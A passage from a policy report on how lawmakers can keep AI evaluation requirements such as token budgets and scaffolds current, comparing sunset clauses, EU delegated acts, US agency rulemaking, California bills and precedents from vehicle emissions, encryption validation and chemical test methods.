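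The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* found that expiry dates for agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains. Expiry dates for rules helped only where legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they acted; elsewhere, the dates became symbolic. These results deserve some caution because Quandt, who wrote the study, works for the Cicero Institute, which calls it the most rigorous test to date. The study also doesn't show whether legislators corrected outdated technical figures, since the gains it measured were economic.

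Texas has a permanent commission for sunset reviews. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that one set of reviews produced 100 proposed changes to statutes, 106 instructions to managers and an estimated $135 million in savings over five years. A commission can look for waste in an agency's accounts, but to find a capability that earlier tests missed, someone has to test the model again with better methods. The legislature has to pay for that work before the renewal vote. Many states seem to have underestimated the cost of reviews. Gersen recounts that half the states adopted sunset laws from 1976 onwards, and that the laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain.

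### Opponents and investors

Opponents of a temporary federal law only have to block its renewal, whereas repealing a permanent one usually requires both houses of Congress and the president. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed in 2004 after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. AI developers would be well placed to block the renewal of a testing rule because they are few and well funded, and know the subject better than anyone else.

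*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) defends sunsets on surveillance and other security powers because they make Congress reconsider the balance between security and liberty. The government wants to keep these powers, so it has a reason to produce evidence that they work. With a testing rule, however, developers have the best evidence about whether the test still works, and those that want the rule to lapse have a reason to withhold it.

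Even so, lawmakers who favour testing may have to accept an expiry date, because the alternative may be no rule at all. Gersen thinks a temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass initially than a permanent one.

The other common worry is that companies won't invest in complying with a rule that may soon disappear. Gersen accepts that they may do too little if compliance is expensive and they expect the rule to lapse. He adds that their weak response can mislead the legislature into ending a rule that deserved to continue. A developer might assign a few junior staff to testing for two years, find nothing and cite the result as proof that the tests were pointless.

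Ranchordás takes the opposing view in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015). She argues that legal certainty does not require laws to stay the same forever, and that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep the law in step with society, which makes it more certain in the long run. She is surely right about token budgets, because changing a limit in the test code takes minutes. Specialist staff and secure laboratories are a bigger commitment, but lawmakers can protect that investment by letting the token budget expire while the duty to test continues.

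### Dates in recent AI texts

The four texts below deal with AI models or their auditors. They show how lawmakers currently handle expiry and review dates, though none fixes a token budget.

| Text | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions, and the legislature decides | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | The old definitions stay |
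| California's SB 813, signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency sets criteria for auditors and reviews them | First criteria by 1 January 2028, then "regularly" | The old criteria stay |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, not enacted | Congress renews the testing programme | Within seven years of enactment | The programme ends |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office encourages and helps with reviews | No date in the AI Act; the drafting chairs suggested every two years | The Code stays as it is |

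SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, criticizes the law for requiring only an annual reassessment of this definition. The first model above the threshold came out in February 2025, and she cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A yearly review should easily detect a change of that size. But under the law as enacted in 2025, only the legislature can change the definition, so the department that reviews it could recommend the same correction every year without effect.

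SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no expiry date for the law or for an auditor's designation. An early version limited designations to renewable three-year terms, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). Each auditor would have had to defend its methods again every three years.

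The final law relies on disclosure instead. When auditors apply, they must name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and they must report on their methods every year after that. The agency and the legislature could then notice if an auditor was still using an old method. The agency must revise its criteria as appropriate to keep up with technology and best practice, but the law sets no interval for this and no penalty for neglecting it. The law also doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

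Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day.

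The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the bill had fixed a token budget, and the budget needed for adequate testing grew fourfold a year as in the invented example, the fixed budget would be about 16,000 times too small after seven years. The bill avoids this by calling for tests that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", meaning ways to get past a model's refusals. The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. These deadlines could do more than the expiry date to keep Congress informed, although the bill attaches no consequence to missing them.

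The sunset clause is also oddly drafted, because it ends "the program" but leaves the rest of the Act in place, including the duty to take part and the ban on deploying a system without taking part. Read literally, the Act would then forbid developers to deploy an advanced system until they joined a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably treat the duty as having lapsed too, but the bill should state this.

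The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. In a statement published with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired its drafting asked the European Commission for a way to update it. They wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, which could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting, and emergency updates that would take effect immediately in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models, would issue guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

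The chairs also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments in frontier AI, and asked for a foresight unit to do this. A review every two years will achieve little if the reviewers must first catch up on what has happened since the last one.

The Code also contains a loose form of expiry for test results. When a company carries out a new full risk assessment, it may reuse parts of an earlier one that are "still appropriate", so an old test result expires when it no longer meets that standard. The company is the first to judge this, and it saves money whenever it reuses an old result.

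### A method that lasts six months

A two-year sunset looks weakest when a new testing method appears early. If a law prescribes a particular scaffold and six months later someone publishes one that makes the same models perform far better, testers must keep using the old scaffold for another 18 months, three-quarters of the law's term. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 showed that this case is realistic.

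The sunset may even delay a correction. Gersen reasons that opponents of a law that will lapse in its third year have little reason to try to repeal it in the second. People who want to improve the law can likewise wait for the renewal debate, and busy legislators can tell them to do so.

A shorter term would help, but with a six-month sunset the legislature would have to re-enact the rule twice a year. Few legislatures could work that fast, and opponents would have a chance to end the rule each time.

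For a token budget, lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a figure that will still be adequate on the expiry date. In the invented example, they would start with 160 million tokens instead of 10 million. At the same cost per token as AISI's hacking runs, each attempt would cost about $32. Ten attempts at each of AISI's 71 shorter hacking tasks would cost around $23,000, which is very little for a company that trains leading models. If growth were faster than expected, the larger budget would still go out of date before the expiry date, but later than the smaller one.

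Lawmakers can't set such a margin for a scaffold, because they can't prescribe software that nobody has written yet. They could instead make the clause that names the scaffold lapse when a particular event occurs. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes such clauses from ordinary sunsets and classifies them mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. A testing law might, for example, end the duty to use a named scaffold 60 days after a government institute showed that another one raised the same model's score by at least ten points on the same tasks. The clause could then lapse in about month eight instead of month 24.

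This would leave the developer less certain, though the 60 days would give it time to finish a test already under way. The condition would also have to be hard to dispute, because a developer that preferred the weaker scaffold might challenge the finding in court, and two scaffolds can differ by ten points through luck if there are only a dozen tasks. Above all, the institute would need money and access to the model to keep looking for better methods, because the clause would never lapse if the institute stopped looking.

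### No rule or a stale rule

Letting a figure lapse without a replacement may be worse than keeping the old one. Suppose a law blocks the sale of any model that scores 50% or more on a particular test. If the test is outdated, some dangerous models will get through, but without any test, the models it would have caught will get through too. Continuing to run the old test also preserves a record for comparison and keeps testers in practice. After a gap of a year or two, a regulator might have to rebuild its staff and persuade developers to share their models again.

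Having no rule is better than requiring an outdated test only when people act on a false pass. A minister might cancel other precautions because a model had passed, or a court might excuse a developer that had complied with the law. The outdated test might also take up the time of the only specialists who could run a better one. Without an official pass, people would at least know that they had no official evidence of safety. SB 813 limits the risk that courts will excuse developers by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm that a model has caused.

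Lawmakers can also let the benefit of passing a test expire while keeping the duty to run it. After two years, the developer would still have to run the old test and publish the score, and a model that crossed the danger threshold would still fail. But a pass would no longer count as permission to sell the model or as a defence in court until the legislature had renewed or replaced the threshold. A developer that wanted the benefit back would then have a reason to ask the legislature to debate renewal and to provide evidence that the test still worked.

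## Giving a regulator the power to amend the figures

A legislature can pass a law once and let an executive body change certain figures in it, such as a token budget, without a new vote. This is called delegated amendment. The EU AI Act allows it for the computing threshold that determines which general-purpose models face the strictest duties. The threshold's history shows how quickly a regulator corrects a figure that governments and experts already consider outdated. It can't show how long a token budget stays useful, because the threshold concerns coverage, not elicitation.

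### How the EU power works

Most changes to the AI Act need new legislation, which the European Commission proposes and the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must both approve. According to a guide from ITM (2025), the Commission can change the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses without new legislation, and it must review the list every year.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (FLOP). The third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators, and the paragraph sets no date for either change.

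Under Article 97, the Commission would have to consult experts chosen by each member state before raising the threshold to 10²⁶. It would decide how long to consult them, and would normally also publish the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the change, it would notify the Parliament and the Council, which would each have three months to object and could each extend that period by another three months. Either could block the new figure but not edit it. Either could also revoke the Commission's power altogether, though this would not undo changes already in force. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

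Once a draft is ready, the formal steps take about four months, or seven with the extension. That would be fast enough for a token budget if the regulator started early. In the invented example, the outsider's score passes the 50% danger line in month 15. With a seven-month procedure, the regulator would have to publish its draft by month 8, when the outsider could reach about 41% and the official score was still 30%. At that point, the test would not yet have produced a wrong result. The regulator should also choose a budget that suits the month when it takes effect, because the outsider's budget would more than double during the procedure.

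### Why the power does not reach model evaluation

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the list of delegated powers in *Article 97* does not include Article 55. The closest powers on the list concern the threshold, the criteria for designating individual models and the documents that developers must keep. The 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Articles 51 and 55. Two delegated powers that the Omnibus added concern high-risk systems and the categories of system that outside assessors may certify.

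The omission makes sense because Article 55 contains no figure to amend. It requires developers to use protocols that reflect the state of the art, so a better method can become part of their duty without any change to the text. But if the Commission found that developers were testing with far too few tokens, it could not write a minimum number of tokens into Article 55 by delegated act.

The regulator would have some indirect options. Article 53 allows it to amend the annex on technical documentation, which already covers evaluation methods and results. It could use that power to make developers disclose the token limit and the number of attempts behind each score, which would expose weak tests without forbidding them.

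Under Article 56, if the AI Office finds the Code of Practice inadequate, the Commission may set common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55. It would do so through an implementing act, which sets out how to apply a law without amending it. A committee of member states would vote on the draft. The rules could perhaps include a token budget. But the Commission endorsed the Code in August 2025, so it would first have to reverse its own assessment.

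The Commission can also test a model itself. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes draft procedures for these evaluations. The procedures cover access to a model's weights and source code and create no new substantive duties. The Commission's testers could use a larger budget than the developer had. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of these concerned independent external evaluations. A regulator can therefore investigate thin testing under the present standard, but it has no number to settle disputes about how much testing is enough.

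### What happened to the 10²⁵ threshold

EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, when only a handful of models, including GPT-4, had used that much computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, later counted 33 that had probably passed the threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out. The newest models in that count are from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher.

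By July 2025 the Commission was under pressure to change the figure. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that experts who had helped draft the Code's safety rules wanted a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany did too, to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September.

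The Commission's internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the items it set aside included the criteria for designating individual models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission could fine developers from 2 August. On 3 September, 33 months after negotiators chose the threshold of 10²⁵, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act still listed that figure.

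Procedure does not explain the delay. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, so a whole package of amendments got through the Parliament and the Council in little more than eight months. The Commission could have started changing the threshold by itself, but this change to one number was still outstanding almost 14 months after the experts asked for it. The Omnibus had a deadline, because many duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August, while nothing similar forced a decision on the threshold.

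The Commission could defend its caution on the grounds that companies had prepared for enforcement assuming a threshold of 10²⁵, and a late change might have left some of them unprepared. An old threshold also does less damage because the Commission can place a model below it in the strict category. Its guidance on AI agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that choice. A developer above the threshold can likewise argue that its model does not belong in the strict category. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the Act's ability to keep up by pointing to advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

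It was also a harder decision than changing a token budget, which would alter how developers test without releasing any of them from the duty to test. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of these, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10²⁶. A tenfold increase in the threshold would therefore have removed the presumption from the other 23, including both models from Mistral, the only EU company on the list.

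In another respect the threshold was easier to correct, because powerful governments wanted the correction and developers stood to gain from it. Developers have no such reason to want a larger token budget. If a token budget had gone uncorrected for 33 months, and the outsider's budget had quadrupled every year as in the invented example, the official figure would have been about 45 times too small.

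Some critics want the Commission to do more than raise the number. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, argues that training computation may soon be a poor proxy for risk. The Commission could add benchmarks, but it probably lacks the power to drop computation as a measure. It therefore risks repeating the mistake of American officials, who kept raising a limit for supercomputers after the measure had stopped working.

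### What the legislature must keep for itself

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to give the Commission the power to supplement or amend a law, but only its "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power.

The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the courts have had to. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), a letter on the Code of Practice, cites a line of cases beginning with Germany v Commission, in which the Court of Justice reserved essential rules for the legislature and described them as provisions that put the fundamental guidelines of a policy into concrete form. In Parliament v Council (2012), on the surveillance of sea borders, the court added that a rule is essential if it requires political choices between conflicting interests. A court can review whether a figure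 is essential, so the legislature cannot settle the matter by labelling it non-essential.

A dispute over car emissions shows how hard it can be to separate a test from the limit it measures. The EU legislature's Euro 6 standard limited diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Manufacturers tested their cars on rollers in a laboratory, and many models that passed emitted several times the limit on the road. As with an outdated elicitation mandate, passing the test no longer showed what the product did in real use.

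The legislature had left test procedures to the Commission, which introduced a real-driving test with portable measuring equipment. In 2016 the Commission also set "conformity factors", by which it multiplied the limit for cars in the new test. The factor was 2.1 at first and was due to fall to 1.5:

80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

80 × 1.5 = 120 mg/km

The Commission argued that portable equipment was less precise than laboratory equipment and that manufacturers needed time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were struggling with air pollution, challenged the factors in court.

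In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for the cities. The Commission could adapt the test, but the limit of 80 was an essential element, and a car that could emit 168 on the road was not really subject to it. The court annulled the factors, though it kept them in effect for a transitional period. (The Commission had acted under an older procedure than Article 290, with the same restriction to non-essential elements.)

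Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside. It ruled that the cities had no right to bring the case because the rule did not directly affect their power to restrict traffic. The court did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The General Court's reasoning on essential elements is therefore not binding, but no higher court has rejected it.

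### Whether a token budget is essential

In a law on AI testing, the danger threshold is like the emissions limit, and the token budget is like the test procedure. By that analogy, a regulator could raise the budget but could not raise the threshold to compensate.

A developer might reply that the two are hard to separate. In the invented example, each doubling of the budget adds 8 points to the model's score. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 160 million adds 32 points, which has the same effect on that model as keeping the old budget and lowering the danger threshold from 50% to 18%. A developer whose model had passed under the old budget could no longer sell it. It could say that the regulator had made a political choice about how much risk society should accept and presented it as a technical adjustment.

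The regulator can draw a fairly good answer from the General Court's 2018 reasoning. Moving the test from rollers to the road also made the same limit much harder to meet, and the court treated the move as a proper use of the Commission's power. A larger token budget is similar if it brings the test closer to what real attackers do. The regulator would have a weaker case if it used the budget to impose a stricter policy, for instance by testing for what a hostile state could do when the law is aimed at criminal gangs.

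The legislature can prevent much of this argument by making the political choice itself. It could require tests to show what a criminal group with $100,000 could get from a model, set the consequence of failing, and let the regulator set the number of tokens and attempts and choose the scaffold. The court could then compare the regulator's figures with the standard in the law. A law that told the regulator to set "appropriate" budgets would also let it choose the attacker, and that choice looks much more like an essential element.

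The appeal also affects who could sue. A developer could probably challenge a budget that applied directly to its models. A city or charity that thought the budget too small would have to prove that the rule affected it directly, which Paris, Brussels and Madrid failed to do. Member states, the Parliament and the Council can sue without proving this, but they may choose not to. A regulator worried about litigation would therefore have more reason to set the budget too low than too high.

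### Agency rules in the United States

American lawmakers can also put a figure in a statute or leave it to an agency. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the two options for defining the most advanced models, which is again a question of coverage. Agencies can usually act faster than Congress and know more about technical subjects. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. A definition can also combine the two approaches, as in President Biden's executive order, which described dangerous models in general terms and told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department did so, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied.

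An agency that wants to change a figure must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them. The final rule can take effect no sooner than 30 to 60 days after it is published. LawAI estimates that going from proposal to final rule takes from several months to several years. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. In the invented example, if the procedure took two years, the budget proposed at the start would be 16 times too small by the end.

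An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", for instance if following them would be impracticable. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or set a deadline for the final rule.

| Route | What it could change in a testing law | Time once a proposal is ready |
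|---|---|---|
| New EU legislation | Anything | About eight months for the Digital Omnibus, which had a deadline |
| EU delegated act | Non-essential parts covered by the power | About four to seven months |
| Ordinary US agency rule | Whatever Congress has authorised | Several months to several years |
| US agency rule with good cause | The same | Much less, if the exception survives a challenge |

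Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a vague law. Under the Chevron doctrine, they had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), and an agency's interpretation now prevails only if it persuades the judge.

LawAI's analysis illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would have to decide for itself which definition fitted the statute better, unless it found that Congress had left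 the choice to the department.

An agency could easily have the same trouble with elicitation. Suppose Congress required "adequate" testing and an agency then announced that anything below 50 million tokens was inadequate. A developer that had used 10 million could argue that its own reading of "adequate" was just as good, and the agency could no longer count on courts to defer to it. The developer would have a much weaker case if the statute expressly told the agency to set a minimum token budget and keep it current. Maldonado wants Congress to give a similar task to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would develop a capability-based definition of a frontier model and a process for regularly updating it.

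Congress would still have to decide how much the power covers. If it covers only tokens, the agency could not respond when the largest gains start to come from scaffolds. If it covers anything that might improve a test, developers may invoke doctrines that limit how much power Congress can delegate. The nondelegation doctrine has been easy to satisfy, because Congress needs only to supply an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court kept that test in 2025. The newer major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, is harder to predict. Congress could reduce the legal risk by listing the test settings that the agency may specify, such as tokens, attempts, fine-tuning and tools, and by naming the kind of attacker that the tests should represent.

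### The power in SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how a legislature can make only part of a threshold amendable. An early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The second test would have covered efficient models that used less computation. Legislators later replaced it with a cost requirement, so the bill covered only models that exceeded the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train.

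From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. LawAI notes in its analysis that computation tends to get cheaper. If its price fell by three-quarters, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $30 million, and the model would no longer be covered. The agency could not have changed that by lowering the computing threshold.

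A testing law could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a regulator may raise the token budget, but the statute caps the cost of each test at $50,000. Once a test costs that much, the regulator can raise the budget only as fast as tokens get cheaper, even if attackers have become richer or found a more expensive method that works. If lawmakers want a cap, they should let the regulator amend it too, or at least set it high enough that tests will not reach it for many years.

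Under SB 1047, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until the agency adopted its own. This was a sensible way to avoid a gap in the law if the agency did nothing, but it would also have let the agency leave the old numbers in place indefinitely. SB 53, which California did enact, gives its agency even less power, since the agency only recommends new definitions each year.

### Accountability and capture

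The usual democratic objection is that unelected officials would be deciding which models may go on sale. The Parliament's right to object is a real check, but it doesn't allow the Parliament to amend a measure. In February 2016 a motion to block the conformity factors failed by 317 votes to 323. Members who accepted the road test but disliked the factors could not vote to change 2.1 to 1.5. They could only reject the whole measure, and with it the Commission's best answer to the failure of the laboratory test.

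For a token budget, the objection is manageable if the legislature has chosen the attacker and the consequences. The regulator could also test a sample of models under the old and new budgets before making a change, and publish both sets of scores. Members of parliament can judge a proposal to raise the budget from 10 million tokens to 160 million much better if they know that three models would go from passing to failing, and which ones.

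Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a more serious worry. Developers have the resources to respond to every consultation, and governments may also protect a national industry. In the emissions case, representatives of the member states voted for looser factors than the Commission had first suggested. The campaign to raise the 10²⁵ threshold had a similar motive in France and Germany. But independent experts also wanted it raised, so a higher threshold would not by itself have been evidence of capture.

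One defence is to let the regulator raise a token budget by the quick procedure but require a vote of the legislature to lower it. This rule would not suit every setting, because some steps do become useless, as worked examples did for reasoning models. The regulator should be able to drop such a step quickly if it publishes results showing that scores do not fall without it. Outside testers would need enough access to the models to repeat those results, or the regulator would again be relying on the developers' word.

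### A power that nobody uses

The history of the 10²⁵ threshold suggests that inaction is the greater danger. LexisNexis explains that the Commission may decide when to adopt a measure of this kind if the EU law sets no date. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" act "when necessary", but it is also the first to judge what is necessary. It may delay because it has many other things to do and any new figure will displease someone.

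A deadline would help, but a regulator can still miss it. An EU law on pesticides and similar products required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the General Court held that the Commission had broken the law. Sweden could win only because the law set a date. Even so, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, nearly four years late. At the growth rate in the invented example, a token budget updated four years late would be 256 times too small.

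Delay should therefore have consequences for someone who can end it. Under both Article 51(3) and SB 1047, the old figure stays in force if the regulator does nothing, and developers would usually prefer that for a token budget. A legislature could instead require the regulator to confirm or change the budget every year and publish the test results behind its decision. If the regulator missed the deadline, passing the test would no longer give developers permission to sell, as with the expiring benefit described in the last section. Developers would then want a decision too.

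## Keeping test methods in an annex that the regulator updates

A regulator that puts off changing a number in a law may be more willing to update a technical list. Lawmakers can take advantage of this by splitting the rule in two. The law states the duty, such as finding out what a criminal group could do with a model, and a separate document lists the accepted methods and figures. If the regulator can revise that document by a lighter procedure than amending the law, it is an updatable annex. (China's reference appendix is not one, because it is part of the national standard.)

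A law can refer to such a document in two ways. A dated reference names one edition, such as "Elicitation Methods, January 2027". Later editions have no legal effect until someone amends the reference, so it can go out of date like any other fixed mandate. An undated reference leaves out the date and is usually read as meaning the current edition, although that edition may itself be out of date.

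### Binding people to text that nobody has written yet

The legal objection to undated references is that they can let a private group change the law. If a law requires developers to follow the latest edition of the group's testing manual, the group can change developers' legal duties by publishing a new edition. No legislator has read the new text, no official is answerable for it, and a developer may break the law without knowing that it has changed.

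American federal agencies cannot normally make regulations this way. They may adopt an outside document without reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, but the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) limits each approval to one edition and excludes future revisions. To adopt a new edition, an agency must publish a notice, amend the Code of Federal Regulations and put a copy on file. As of August 2026, eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* still requires the agency to state the document's date and edition. An agency that incorporated a scaffold would therefore have to specify one version, even if its programmers changed it every week.

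The Office of the Federal Register also presumes that an agency's own documents are unsuitable for incorporation by reference into its rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce, so if Commerce issued a rule on AI testing, it might have to print CAISI's figures in the rule itself. The Department of Energy, which would run the testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, could more easily incorporate a CAISI document, though only one edition at a time. Congress could avoid these limits by creating a lighter procedure in the statute.

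### Approved algorithms for encryption products

American agencies that protect sensitive information with encryption must use products validated by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. From May 2001, NIST's standard for these products was FIPS 140-2, which set the general requirements and left the approved algorithms to annexes. AES, now the most common encryption algorithm, followed that November, and NIST could approve it by adding it to an annex, without reissuing the standard.

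The requirements in FIPS 140-2 that were outside its annexes went out of date. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, the standard kept its 2001-era rules on software and never required tests against non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret key by measuring, for example, a device's power use. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, added such tests at the higher security levels. An annex for AI testing would likewise let the regulator update only what the annex covers. If it listed only token budgets, the regulator could raise them every month but could not require fine-tuning.

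FIPS 140-3 takes its main requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. These requirements change slowly, and NIST shares control of them with other countries. NIST keeps the lists of approved algorithms, which change faster, in its own publications, so it can update them by itself.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run jointly by NIST and the Canadian government, allowed a long transition. It began validating products under the new standard in September 2020 and stopped accepting most applications under the old one in April 2022. Its schedule kept existing FIPS 140-2 certificates valid until 21 September 2026, then moved them to a "Historical" list. Agencies may keep using a product on that list in existing systems, but Gervis (2025) explains in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* that its maker can't use the old certificate to support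 new federal sales. Certificates under the new standard last five years.

The Historical list is a sensible compromise between accepting an old result forever and withdrawing the product immediately. The equivalent for an AI model that passed an old test would be to let existing customers keep it while requiring a retest before new sales. But a six-year transition is far too long for a token budget. At the fourfold annual growth in the invented example, the old budget would be 4,096 times too small by the end.

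A shorter transition requires enough testers. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that one Intel product spent at least 341 days in the validation queue, 250 of them before the review began. If AI developers had to wait that long for a government laboratory, the annex might change twice before they got a result.

NIST also has an easier legal position than an AI regulator would. FIPS 140 determines what the government may use, and a company that dislikes the annex can sell to other customers. A law that bans the sale of untested models leaves developers no such choice, so courts would probably examine more closely how the regulator changed its annex.

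### Test methods for chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to provide safety data on the substances they sell. Regulation 440/2008 lists test methods for producing this data, most of them developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The European Commission updates the list after a committee of member states gives its opinion. Lawyers call these updates "adaptations to technical progress".

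For years the Commission copied each test method into the regulation in full. The original regulation was 739 pages long (EUR-Lex, *Council Regulation (EC) No 440/2008*, 2008). In 2017 the Commission added a chapter, *B.60 In Vitro Skin Sensitisation*, that is equivalent to an OECD method from 2015. Publishing updates also took time. The European Commission (2019) adopted one update on 31 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal eight weeks later.

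In May 2008, before the regulation was in force, the European Parliament called the procedures for accepting new methods slow and cumbersome, by 508 votes to 6, according to Parltrack. It let the regulation through because the Commission had promised fewer steps and new deadlines. A decade later Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, complained to the European Ombudsman about continuing delays. The Ombudsman found no specific maladministration but asked the Commission to speed up and to start its own work while the OECD was still finishing a method. In *Our complaint leads to EU plans to speed up process for introducing*, the group counted 25 out-of-date tests among the 66 for human health, some five years behind the OECD's version.

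The European Commission then replaced the full descriptions with a table of references. In its draft, *Commission Regulation amending, for the purpose of its adaptation to technical progress* (2022), it acknowledged that repeating the descriptions had caused delays and left companies unsure which method to use. It also deleted descriptions that no longer matched the latest international version and removed six tests that it no longer considered appropriate. The final regulation is dated 3 March 2023.

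A few cases show the delay between the OECD issuing a test method and the EU listing it. ALTEX's *OECD issues new and updated in vitro and in chemico Test Guidelines* (2019) dates a new eye-irritation test, number 494, to June 2019. The OECD's *In vitro Macromolecular Test Method* (2019), number 496, followed in October. ESTIV's *OECD published 6 new test guidelines* dates an updated skin test, 442C, to 30 June 2022, and the OECD dates a revision of 496 to 25 June 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573* (2025) adopted that revision on 18 December 2025. The last column below applies the growth rate from the invented example to show how the same delay would affect a token budget.

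| Method | OECD date | EU date | Delay | Token budget too small by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494, new | June 2019 | March 2023 | 44 months | About 170 times |
| 496, new | October 2019 | March 2023 | 40 months | About 100 times |
| 442C, updated | June 2022 | March 2023 | 8 months | About 2.5 times |
| 496, revised | June 2024 | December 2025 | 18 months | About 8 times |

The eight-month delay was partly luck, because the OECD published that update just as the Commission was preparing its reform. The 18-month delay is probably a better guide to the present system. By then nobody had to copy out the methods, so the delay must have had other causes. About nine months passed before the Commission published a draft, on 3 April 2025 according to Freyr Solutions' *EU Commission proposes amendments to Regulation 440/2008 for updated test methods* (2025). Public comment took four weeks, and adoption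 came seven and a half months after that. The Commission also updates the table in batches, so a method that just misses one batch waits a long time for the next. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2492* (2024) came 18 months after the reform, and the next update came 15 months later.

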